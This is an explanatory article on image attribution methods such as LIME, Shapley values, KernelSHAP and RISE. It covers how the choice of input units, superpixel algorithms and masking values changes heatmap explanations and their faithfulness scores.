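# Choosing the Input Units for Image Attribution, and How People Judge the Explanations

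## How an image attribution is computed

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that turns a picture into numbers, one for each label it has learned. For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the number for "dog" might be 0.9. An image attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each part of the picture raised or lowered one of those numbers. Attributions usually appear as heatmaps, with the high-scoring parts of the photograph tinted red. Engineers use them to check whether a model relies on the dog or on the grass around it. Attribution is part of explainable AI, the field of making the behaviour of complicated models understandable.

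Computing an image attribution starts with choosing the input unit, the smallest part of the picture that gets its own score. The unit can be a single pixel, a square, a patch of similar colour or the outline of a whole object, and the method always shows or hides it as one piece. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has about 50,000 pixels. That is far too many to test in combination, and a single pixel means little to a viewer. So most methods that work by hiding parts of the image group the pixels first, and different groupings give different scores.

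### Hiding parts of the picture

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods share one idea: take away some of the input and see how the model's behaviour changes. They sort the methods by how each one removes features, which behaviour it examines and how it summarises the result. Their framework takes the features themselves as given. For images somebody has to make them first, so the procedure runs like this:

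1. Divide the image into $M$ input units.
2. Choose some coalitions. A coalition is a subset of the units that stays visible while the rest disappears.
3. For each coalition, fill the hidden units with a masking value, such as black, grey or the mean colour.
4. Run the model on each masked image and record its output for the label of interest.
5. Combine the recorded outputs into one score per unit.

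The replacement used for a hidden region in step 3 can affect the scores. A model can't be told that a region is absent, so the method has to fill it with something, which the model then processes as part of the image. If the dog and the masking value are both black, hiding the body barely changes the image, and the body's score shrinks for a reason that has little to do with what the model learned. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raised the related worry that some half-masked pictures may be unlike anything in the training data, and that the network's response to them could distort the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a heatmap means little unless its maker also reports how absence was represented.

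The output in step 4 can be any number, not only a class probability. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) explains whole captions by masking part of the image and measuring how much the caption's meaning changes. It measures this change by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence.

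### A dog in three pieces

Suppose the photograph has only three units: the dog's head (H), its body (B) and the grass (G). These form eight coalitions, few enough to run the model on all of them.

| Visible units | Model's score for "dog" |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| H | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 |
| G | 0 |
| H, B | 0.8 |
| H, G | 0.5 |
| B, G | 0.3 |
| H, B, G | 0.9 |

The grass contributes nothing by itself or next to the head, but it contributes 0.1 next to the body. The table contains all the information about these three units under this masking value, but it doesn't give a single contribution for the grass, because the amount depends on which other units are present. Step 5 is therefore to choose a rule for calculating one.

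The crudest rule starts with the full picture and hides one unit at a time. It gives the head 0.6, the body 0.4 and the grass 0.1. These add up to 1.1, more than the 0.9 to be shared out, because the rule credits the full joint effect of two units to each of them.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) instead averages the model's output over many random masks that leave a given spot visible. Applied to the dog, with all eight coalitions equally likely, this gives 0.675, 0.55 and 0.425. The order is the same, but the grass now looks nearly as important as the body because its average includes masks that also leave the head visible. RISE scores rank places in an image well but are a poor measure of how much each one contributed.

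### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME replaces the complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly near the image in question, and then reads the scores off the simple one. For images the units are superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, and LIME greys out the hidden ones. (Cafagna and colleagues also use "superpixel" for the squares of a plain grid, which are a different thing.)

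Write a coalition as a string of ones and zeros, $z_i = 1$ if unit $i$ is visible. The simple model is a weighted sum,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i ,$$

and LIME picks the coefficients $\phi_i$ that make this quantity small over a random sample of coalitions:

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $f(z)$ is the real model's output on the masked image, and $D(z)$ is the distance between that image and the original. The function $\pi(z)$ gives lightly masked images more weight than heavily masked ones, so the fit is a weighted linear regression. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a limited number of units (ten, in the paper's image examples) and fits coefficients only for those.

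The coefficients depend on the width $\sigma$, and nothing in the photograph determines which width to use. In the dog example, as $\sigma$ becomes very small, only the full picture and the three pictures with one unit hidden still affect the fit. The fit then passes exactly through those four points and gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the same as hiding one unit at a time. If $\sigma$ is so large that all eight coalitions weigh the same, the coefficients become 0.55, 0.30 and 0.05, and the fitted sum for the full picture is 0.85, while the model's output is 0.9.

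Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. A weighted sum may approximate the model poorly if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the image. Superpixels are also the wrong units for explaining some predictions. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no pattern of visible and hidden superpixels can explain why, because the tone covers the whole image.

### Shapley values

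Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an image attribution, the players are the units and the payoff is the model's output. The computation starts from the fully masked image, reveals the units one at a time, and credits each unit with the change in output it causes. That change depends on which units were revealed earlier, so the Shapley value is the unit's average credit over every possible order.

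| Order of arrival | H adds | B adds | G adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, B, G | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H, G, B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, H, G | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B, G, H | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| G, H, B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| G, B, H | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Every row adds up to 0.9, so the averages must too. This property is additive completeness: the scores sum to the model's output minus its output with everything masked. (A viewer who calls a heatmap "complete" usually means something else.)

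Orders that put the same units ahead of $i$ give the same change, so one can group them and write the average as a sum over coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all units, $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the units in $S$ are visible, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the units in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

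Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the argument for preferring this average to others that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Among all explanations that are weighted sums, only the Shapley values have three properties at once: the scores account for the full output, a missing unit scores zero, and a unit's score does not fall if the model changes so that the unit adds at least as much as before in every coalition.

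The theorem is correct, but people sometimes read too much into it. It assumes a fixed mapping from coalitions back to pictures, so someone must already have chosen the units and the masking value. Given head, body and grass as the units, only one attribution satisfies the criteria, but the criteria can't be used to judge whether those were the right units.

### KernelSHAP

The cost of the exact calculation doubles with every added unit. Three units need 8 runs of the model, 20 need about a million, and 50 would need about $10^{15}$. Lundberg and Lee's way around this is KernelSHAP, which gets Shapley values out of the same kind of regression that LIME uses. It drops LIME's distance-based weights and puts these in their place:

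$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of visible units. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one. In practice that means two hard constraints: $\phi_0$ must equal the output with everything masked, and the scores must make up the whole difference between that and the full output. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with all coalitions included, the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

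The dog example is small enough to check by hand. With three units, all six coalitions between the empty and full pictures have weight 1/3, so unweighted least squares is enough. Because the scores must sum to 0.9, the prediction for head plus body is 0.9 minus the grass score, so any error in it is an error in the grass score. The same holds for the other pairs. Each unit's score therefore has two targets: what the unit adds to an empty picture and what it adds to everything else. These are 0.5 and 0.6 for the head, 0.2 and 0.4 for the body, and 0 and 0.1 for the grass. Least squares gives the midpoints, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.05, which already sum to 0.9. (If they didn't, the constraint would shift all three by the same amount.) Additive completeness guarantees an exact match only for the empty and full pictures. For head plus grass, the fit predicts 0.60, but the model gave 0.5.

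The weights become very uneven as the number of units grows. For ten units, a coalition with one visible unit or one hidden unit has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition with five visible units has a weight of about 0.0014. KernelSHAP therefore samples coalitions in proportion to their weight and fits the regression to the sample. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions (2016)* used two decision trees to compare this kind of regression with averaging over a sample of orders, and the regression gave much more accurate estimates.

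Sampling makes the scores a little random. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) ran the method 250 times on one prediction from a census dataset and found that nearly all of its error came from variation between runs rather than systematic bias. They reduced this variation by pairing each sampled coalition with its opposite, which shows exactly what the first one hides. Cafagna and colleagues removed the randomness by taking the highest-weight coalitions first, and report errors orders of magnitude smaller than with random sampling. However, their test used between an eighth and a half of all possible coalitions, which is feasible only with a small number of units.

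### Gradient methods

Some attribution methods use gradients instead of hiding units. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as some number inside the computation changes. Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) starts from a baseline picture, usually all black, and fades it into the photograph. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by that pixel's total change. Between 20 and 300 evaluations are enough, and the pixel scores satisfy additive completeness. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at the last convolutional layer of a network, where the picture has become a stack of small grids, each showing where some learned pattern appears. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the grids up and discards negative values. For VGG, a widely used network at the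 time, this gives a map of 14 by 14 cells, which is then enlarged to the size of the photograph. The map's values do not in general sum to the output. Nobody has to draw units on the image for either method, because the pixel grid sets the resolution of Integrated Gradients and the network's architecture sets that of Grad-CAM.

### Insertion and deletion curves

So the same photograph can get many different attributions, and it would help to know which are faithful, meaning they reflect what affects the model's output. Comparing a heatmap with a box that a person drew around the dog doesn't measure faithfulness, because the model may have used the grass. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that rely on the model's output instead of human annotations.

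The deletion curve plots the model's output as pixels are removed from the photograph a few at a time, highest score first. If the highest-scoring pixels are the ones that matter most to the model, the output collapses early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion curve starts from a blurred copy and plots the output as the pixels are restored in the same order, so a large area indicates a good attribution.

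For the dog example, we treat the units as equal in size and use the outputs in the first table for both tests. Removing the head, then the body, then the grass gives deletion outputs of 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0, with an area of 0.25. Adding them in the same order gives insertion outputs of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, with an area of about 0.58. Reversing the order swaps the two areas. Because only the order affects the scores, an attribution that gave the head 0.88 and the other two 0.01 each would score the same as the Shapley values, provided the tie was broken by ranking the body ahead of the grass.

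The masking value also affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues blur for insertion because shapes pasted on a flat canvas can create false evidence, such as an oval region that looks like a balloon. They use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence (2022)*, sharp maps tend to do well on the deletion curve and spread-out maps on the insertion curve. The paper prefers deletion because it tests the model on images close to the original. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis (2021)* also prefers deletion, and adds that the first few steps largely decide either score. The argument is reasonable, but both papers proposed methods that did worse than RISE on insertion.

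In the original comparison, on the ResNet50 network, RISE beat LIME on both tests, scoring 0.108 against 0.122 for deletion and 0.727 against 0.694 for insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues blamed LIME's superpixels for its weaker maps. They may be right, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of superpixels, because RISE also used a different scoring rule and 8,000 masks, compared with 1,000 samples for LIME.

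## How the choice of units changes the attribution

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) varied the units, the scoring rule and the sampling separately to find out which choices matter most. They ran more than 300 combinations with three networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They tested each attribution by deleting pixels in two orders, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and taking the difference between the network's average outputs in the two runs.

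Switching from 49 grid patches (equal rectangles, whatever they contain) to about 49 superpixels raised this difference by 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points. Changing the scoring rule while keeping the same units moved it by at most 1.2 points. When the scores were blended across unit borders, switching units raised the difference by only 1.0 to 1.6 points, and changing the scoring rule moved it by up to 1.3. The choice of units therefore matters at least about as much as the scoring rule, which gets most of the attention in this literature.

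Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that the choice of image pieces "defines the question that the explanation answers". If the units are head, body and grass, one can ask how much the head contributed, but no scoring rule can answer that question if the units are squares that each contain some head and some grass. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, add that a new segmentation changes how many scores the regression has to estimate and how plausible the masked images look.

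### Merging units

Suppose a model outputs 1 when parts a, b and c of a picture are all visible, and 0 otherwise. If we reveal the parts one at a time, the output changes from 0 to 1 only when the last one appears, so that part gets all the credit for that order. Each part comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

If a and b form a single unit instead, only two orders remain, and c comes last in one of them. Its score rises to 1/2, and the merged unit gets the other 1/2. The model, the photograph and the masking value stay the same. Both attributions satisfy additive completeness, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the change in units. Neither is wrong, because c is one of three indispensable units in the first case and one of two in the second.

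Merging units doesn't always change the scores of the others. The Shapley value splits every joint effect equally among the units that produce it, and merging a and b turned a three-way split into a two-way split. In the dog example, merging any two of head, body and grass leaves the third's score unchanged, because no effect in that table depends on all three. An outside unit's score can change only if it shares a joint effect with at least two of the merged units. A network that recognises objects from combinations of many parts probably has many such joint effects.

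LIME is even more sensitive to where the boundaries fall. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) analysed a simple detector that outputs 1 when every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than some threshold. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel scores 1 and the others score 0. If the shape spreads over $p$ superpixels, then with black as the masking value and a large width $\sigma$, each of them scores about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 1/2 for two superpixels and 1/16 for five. Even a sliver of the shape in another superpixel counts, so moving a boundary by a few pixels can halve a score. The total also shrinks, to about 5/16 for five superpixels, whereas Shapley values would still add up to 1.

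The same paper also identifies a case in which the boundaries hardly matter. Let the model be linear, a weighted sum of pixel values with weight $w_u$ on pixel $u$. Write $x_u$ for the pixel's value in the photograph and $r_u$ for the value that replaces it under a mask. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, given enough samples, the LIME score of superpixel $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{u \in j} w_u\,(x_u - r_u),$$

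whatever the width $\sigma$. Each pixel contributes its weight times the change that masking makes to it, and the superpixel collects the total. If $r_u$ stays fixed, merging two superpixels adds their scores and leaves all the others alone. The choice of units then affects only the resolution of the heatmap.

The linear formula is a useful guide to what can go wrong, but it describes modern classifiers only roughly. Garreau and Mardaoui approximated several networks by linear functions, using Integrated Gradients summed over each superpixel, and compared the top five superpixels with LIME's. The overlap (shared superpixels as a fraction of all those that either method picked) was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a twelve-layer network on the same small images. For InceptionV3, a large network applied to ordinary photographs, it was 0.35, compared with about 0.05 for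 a random choice.

### A small mark in a large unit

Suppose a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is divided into 16 squares of 56 by 56, and one corner square shows grass with a watermark of 20 by 20 pixels on it. The model relies on the watermark, and hiding that square lowers its output by 0.8 whatever else is visible. The square therefore gets a score of 0.8, which is correct. But every pixel in a unit gets the same score, so the heatmap tints all 3,136 pixels of the square, 87% of which are grass. An engineer looking at the heatmap could easily conclude that the model relies on grass.

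The watermark can also disappear from the attribution. Suppose it raises the output by 0.8 and the grass around it lowers the output by 0.7. A unit containing both then scores 0.1 and looks unimportant. The linear formula has the same problem because positive and negative terms inside a superpixel cancel. Telnoff and colleagues found something similar in practice, where superpixels often obscured a document classifier's reliance on printed identification codes.

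### The cost of many units

Smaller units would separate the watermark from the grass, but they make the scores much harder to compute. $M$ units form $2^M$ coalitions, so as $M$ grows, 2,048 runs soon cover almost none of them.

| Units | Coalitions | Share covered by 2,048 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,048 | all |
| 16 | 65,536 | 3% |
| 64 | about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | about $10^{-16}$ |
| 256 | about $1.2 \times 10^{77}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-74}$ |

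Cafagna and colleagues divide a photograph of a person drinking into 16, 64 and 256 squares and give KernelSHAP 2,048 runs each time. They present the results as an example of how explanations become unreliable, but the example uses a single picture and doesn't include an error measurement. Their solution is to use fewer units, such as 11 regions that a method called Deep Feature Factorization extracts from the network. With 11 regions, 2,048 runs give the exact answer.

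The last column of the table overstates the difficulty of sampling. If a model only added up the contributions of its units, 257 well-chosen runs would determine all 256 scores and the constant. Joint effects between units make sampling hard, and the choice of coalitions then matters a great deal. With 16 units, 2,048 runs that take the highest-weight coalitions first reach those with four units visible or four hidden. With 256 units, the same number of runs covers only a small part of the coalitions with two units visible or two hidden, and none with half the picture masked.

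Pihlgren and Främling tested this order with about 49 units, and it did badly. For KernelSHAP with 400 runs, it scored 17.3% on their measure, against 22.3% for coalitions drawn at random. Cafagna and colleagues reported small errors for the same order, but they tested it with few units. The two findings are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a sampling scheme that works for a dozen units may be a poor choice for fifty.

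Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's scores converge as the number of samples grows. The guarantee is weak because the number of samples required by their theorem rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by 128. This is an upper bound, and the number actually needed may be far lower.

### How fine an explanation a fixed number of runs can recover

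In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) use information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines, to look for a limit that no method could beat. They treat the list of units that matter as the message, and each run of the model on a masked image as one use of the line.

In the version of the argument for LIME, exactly $k$ of the $M$ units matter, and every set of $k$ units is equally likely. The model's output is the sum of the visible units' scores plus Gaussian noise. The noise also represents everything the model does that isn't a sum.

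Identifying the right set takes $\log_2 \binom{M}{k}$ bits of information. One run can supply at most some number of bits, $C$, which is smaller when there is more noise. With $T$ runs, the theorem concerns the inequality

$$\log_2 \binom{M}{k} > T\,C.$$

If the required information per run stays above $C$, the probability of naming exactly the right set goes to zero as $T$ grows, even with better masks or more computing power. If it stays below $C$, searching every possible set finds the right one with probability approaching 1. Karakaya and Ercetin call the largest $M$ that the runs can support the "critical resolution".

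If only a few units matter, the limit is milder than one might expect from the table of coalitions. Identifying 5 units out of 50 takes 21 bits, and identifying 5 out of 500 takes 38, so ten times as many units require less than twice the information. If every unit matters and every score has to be precise, the limit is much stricter, and the number of runs must grow at least in proportion to the number of units.

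Practical methods need more runs than the theoretical limit. In a simulation with 12 units, two of which mattered, the exhaustive search began to succeed at about the predicted number of runs. A regression that favours few non-zero scores, as LIME does, needed more runs, and ordinary least squares, the kind of fit KernelSHAP uses, needed even more.

In a second simulation, on a photograph of an astronaut, Karakaya and Ercetin replaced the neural network with a function that adds up the brightness inside a box around the face, plus noise, so they knew the true scores. They kept the linear regression at 300 runs while dividing the photograph into more and more superpixels. The recovered scores correlated well with the true ones when there were well below 150 superpixels. The correlation dropped quickly as the number approached 300 and eventually fell towards zero.

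The simulation is weak evidence for the theorem, although the paper presents it as confirmation. A linear regression with 300 observations can't determine more than 300 unknowns, which is enough to explain a collapse at about that point. The theorem also holds $k$ fixed, while finer superpixels cut the face into more pieces that matter. And the paper describes its Gaussian noise as a worst case, so a real model might supply more information per run than the calculation allows, which could make a resolution that the calculation rules out achievable. The simulation does support a rule of thumb for regression-based methods, that the number of units should be well below half the number of runs.

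Extra runs may not remove errors caused by joint effects. When Karakaya and Ercetin replaced the random noise with fixed interactions between pairs of units, and used fewer runs than units, neither type of regression could reach a zero error rate.

### Unnatural masked images

The scores also depend on how the network reacts to the masking itself. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm. The network ResNet50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they hid. Scattered black squares resemble a crossword puzzle. When they blacked out a random half of each image in a large test set, predictions shifted towards a few labels of this kind, such as "maze" and "carton". Predictions also changed quickly when they hid the least prominent squares first.

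Masking hidden units with a solid colour distorts the attribution, because revealing a unit both adds its content and removes the masking colour. A patch of plain background can earn a positive score just for not being black. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet50 with eight masking colours and found that the top-scoring units for different colours agreed barely more than random explanations would. They also tested faithfulness by removing the top-scoring units and counting how often the prediction changed, and random scores did about as well as LIME's.

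Changing the size or outline of the units doesn't remove the problem. Jain and colleagues found it with squares from 14 to 56 pixels wide, though it was weaker for very large ones, and also with superpixels. According to *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), both the colour and the shape of a mask can make an image unnatural, and the shape can also reveal what is underneath. A hole that follows an object's outline preserves edges that should have been removed, so the shape of a blacked-out dog is still visible. Square holes add edges that were never in the scene.

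The effect of the masking value depends on the size of the units. LIME's standard software fills a hidden superpixel with that superpixel's own mean colour. Small superpixels tend to be nearly uniform, so this changes them very little. In an example from Sokol and Flach, a classifier labels a photograph "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they masked every segment but one, the probability was still 77% with mean colours but only 9% with black. Under the linear formula, if the model gives every pixel in a superpixel the same weight, the superpixel's score is exactly zero, however large that weight is, because the differences from the mean cancel.

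An early remedy, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), was to replace LIME's grey with realistic content from an image generator. Jain and colleagues instead used vision transformers, which cut the image into small squares and process each one as a separate token. These networks can run with some tokens missing, so nothing has to fill the removed region, and LIME's scores no longer depend on a masking colour. However, the units have to follow the token grid. If the edge of a superpixel runs through a token, removing the superpixel removes the whole token.

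Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a recent example of the problem in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A model correctly labels a brain scan "tumor", but the label changes to "healthy" when irrelevant patches are blacked out, even though the tumour is still in plain view. Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs with a small linear adjustment, fitted so that the prediction on a masked image matches the prediction on the original. The adjustment takes little compute, needs no access to the model's internals, and improved LIME and SHAP rankings on brain scans. The target is a little odd for attribution, because the adjustment is fitted to "tumor" even when the mask covers the tumour itself and the prediction ought to change.

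## Grids and superpixels

The simplest way to make input units is to cut the photograph into equal rectangles. A 7 by 7 grid on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 49 grid patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and the grid is the same for every photograph of that size. Because the cuts don't depend on the picture's content, a patch on the edge of the dog contains both dog and lawn. Superpixel algorithms are designed to avoid such mixtures by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

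Some papers also use "superpixel" for grid squares. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) calls all its units superpixels, whether they are squares, groups of similar pixels or regions outlined by a network trained to find objects.

### How SLIC makes superpixels

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) is a widely used superpixel algorithm. In *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) based it on k-means, a standard way to sort points into groups around $k$ centres. Each pixel is a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. The colour coordinates come from CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

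If we request $k = 50$ superpixels for a photograph with $N = 224 \times 224 = 50{,}176$ pixels, each superpixel should contain about 1,000 pixels.

1. Place the centres on a regular grid, $S = \sqrt{N/k} \approx 32$ pixels apart.
2. Shift each centre to the spot in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that it doesn't start on an edge or a noisy pixel.
3. Assign each pixel to the centre with the smallest distance $D$. Only nearby centres compete, because each one searches a window of $2S$ by $2S$ pixels.
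4. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. Ten rounds are enough for most photographs.
6. Give stray pixels, which have lost contact with the rest of their superpixel, to a neighbouring one.

The distance combines the difference in colour, $d_c$, with the distance across the picture, $d_s$:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}.$$

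The number $m$ sets how much position counts relative to colour. Suppose a pixel at the tip of the dog's ear lies 10 pixels from a centre on the lawn and 25 pixels from a centre on the head. Its colour differs from the lawn's by 20 and from the head's by 5. With $m = 10$, the default, its combined distance is 20.2 to the lawn and 9.3 to the head, so it joins the head. With $m = 40$, the distances are 23.6 and 31.6, so it joins the lawn. A large $m$ gives compact, nearly square superpixels, while a small $m$ gives ragged ones that follow edges closely. As $m$ grows without limit, colour stops mattering and SLIC produces a grid.

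SLIC is fast because its search windows make the running time depend on the number of pixels but not on the number of superpixels. On an ordinary computer of the time, it took 0.36 seconds to segment a photograph of 320 by 240 pixels. In *Superpixels and Polygons using Simple Non-Iterative Clustering*, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2017) made the algorithm even faster by removing the repeated rounds.

### Quickshift, Felzenszwalb and Compact Watershed

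Quickshift, the default in LIME's software, uses the same five coordinates but has no centres. It estimates how crowded the space is around each pixel, then links the pixel to its nearest neighbour in a more crowded spot. The links form trees, and once the links longer than a chosen maximum are cut, each remaining tree is a superpixel. Users can't set the number of superpixels directly. To get 50, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, had to search for the right maximum length for each photograph. For a picture of a hyena, a maximum of 8.7 gave 50 superpixels and 3.6 gave 200.

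Felzenszwalb's algorithm begins with every pixel as a separate region and joins neighbouring regions, starting with the most similar pixels. It joins two regions only if the colour difference between them is small compared with the differences inside each. The resulting regions vary a lot in size. For example, a clear sky can become one huge region next to dozens of tiny ones in a tree. The user can't set the number of regions.

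Compact Watershed works on a greyscale picture in which bright pixels mark sharp changes of colour. It treats brightness as height, so edges become ridges. Water rises from a set of starting points and fills basins that meet along the ridges, and each basin becomes a superpixel. A compactness penalty makes it harder for water to reach pixels far from its starting point, which keeps the basins similar in size and shape.

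Achanta and colleagues compared the superpixel boundaries from several algorithms with outlines that people had drawn on 300 photographs. With about 500 superpixels per photograph, 84% of the human-drawn edges lay within two pixels of a Felzenszwalb boundary, 82% within two pixels of a SLIC boundary and 79% within two pixels of a Quickshift boundary. This measure favors ragged superpixels, because a longer boundary passes close to more edges. On a second measure, how far superpixels spill over the human outlines, SLIC did best and Felzenszwalb did worse than Quickshift.

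At typical settings the algorithms also produce very different numbers of units. scikit-image's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms*, a demonstration from a popular Python library, gives 194 regions for Felzenszwalb, 196 for SLIC (with a target of 250), 256 for Compact Watershed and 695 for Quickshift on one photograph of an astronaut. Unless these counts are matched, a comparison of two algorithms reflects the number of units as well as their shape.

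### The case for superpixels

Generating superpixels takes very little compute compared with the hundreds or thousands of model runs that follow. It also doesn't require a second network trained to outline objects, whose mistakes would become part of the explanation. Because superpixel algorithms need no training, they run equally well on holiday photos, blood cells and satellite images. They also don't depend on a fixed list of objects. If a classifier relies on a patch of rust or a strip of shadow, an object detector may have no category for it, but a superpixel can still pick it out if its colour differs from its surroundings.

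Superpixel algorithms usually cut an object into several pieces. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, consider this a minor drawback, because the pieces still keep different areas apart and little information is lost. An engineer can roughly add up the scores of several pieces of a dog, but can't split the score of a unit that is half dog and half lawn.

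Because superpixels come from the photograph alone, an engineer can also use the same ones for two different measurements. Shukla (2025) does this in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* to estimate how much a classifier's label "cow" depends on grassland. The method finds the superpixels most strongly associated with a set of grassland pictures and those that most affect the label, then measures how much the two groups of superpixels overlap.

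*A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation* (2024) reports that Stutz and colleagues ranked many superpixel algorithms and recommended six, including SLIC but not Quickshift or Felzenszwalb. However, the ranking was for superpixels in general, and good superpixels don't necessarily give good attributions.

### A test on malaria cells

Schallner and colleagues ran an early test of whether the choice of superpixel algorithm matters for LIME. They trained a ResNet50 network on 26,758 images of single blood cells to recognise malaria, and it reached 96% accuracy on new images. They then took 100 images of infected cells, each with one visible sign of the parasite, and marked the relevant area by hand. The network classified 85 of these cells as infected, and for those the researchers compared LIME's top-scoring superpixel with the hand-marked area.

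They measured agreement with the Jaccard coefficient, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap.

| Algorithm | Mean agreement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Compact Watershed | 0.979 | 0.006 |
| SLIC | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.856 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.523 | 0.215 |

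Compact Watershed did best and Quickshift at its default settings did worst, but Schallner and colleagues had tuned every entry except default Quickshift to maximise average agreement. Tuning raised Quickshift's score by 0.37, while switching from tuned Quickshift to Compact Watershed added only 0.09. They conclude that other algorithms suit LIME better than Quickshift, but tuned Quickshift beat Felzenszwalb. The table shows most clearly that LIME's default settings were a poor choice for these images.

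The top scores are also surprisingly high. For the mean to be 0.979 with almost no spread, a single, evenly sized superpixel would have to match a hand-drawn area almost pixel for pixel in nearly every image. The scores would be easier to explain if the calculation also counted the background, most of which lies outside both regions. It would then favour algorithms that highlight small areas, giving Compact Watershed and SLIC an advantage for that reason alone.

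Even a perfect match with a human marking wouldn't make the attribution faithful. Schallner and colleagues don't claim the ranking holds elsewhere. They expect Compact Watershed to do worse when the relevant features are large and uneven, and think Felzenszwalb might then do best. They planned a second test, on stressed tobacco plants, but dropped it because the classifier's accuracy was only 50%.

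### Squares against SLIC on photographs

Pihlgren and Främling avoided several of these problems. They judged attributions by the network's output instead of human markings, and they requested 49 superpixels from SLIC to match their 49 squares.

Their measure, the difference between the network's average outputs under two orders of deletion, comes from Blücher and colleagues, who call it Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG):

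$$\text{SRG} = \text{average output, least important first} \;-\; \text{average output, most important first}.$$

In the dog example, removing the head, then the body, then the grass gives outputs of 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0, which average 0.30. The opposite order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.55. The SRG is the difference, 0.25. An attribution that ranked the units at random would score zero on average, because the two orders would be equally good.

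Blücher and colleagues proposed SRG because tests that use a single order are easy to distort. Let $r$ be the average output when pixels are removed in random order. If the most important pixels go first, a perfect attribution can beat the random order by at most $r$, since the output can't drop below zero. If the least important go first, the limit is $1 - r$. When the masking value is so disruptive that the output collapses whichever pixels are hidden, $r$ is close to zero, and removing the most important pixels first can hardly separate good attributions from bad. The two limits always add up to 1, so adding the two margins avoids this problem. Blücher and colleagues ranked a handful of attribution methods under 40 combinations of masking value, number of units and network. Removing the most important first produced 17 different rankings, removing the least important first produced 23,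 and SRG produced 7.

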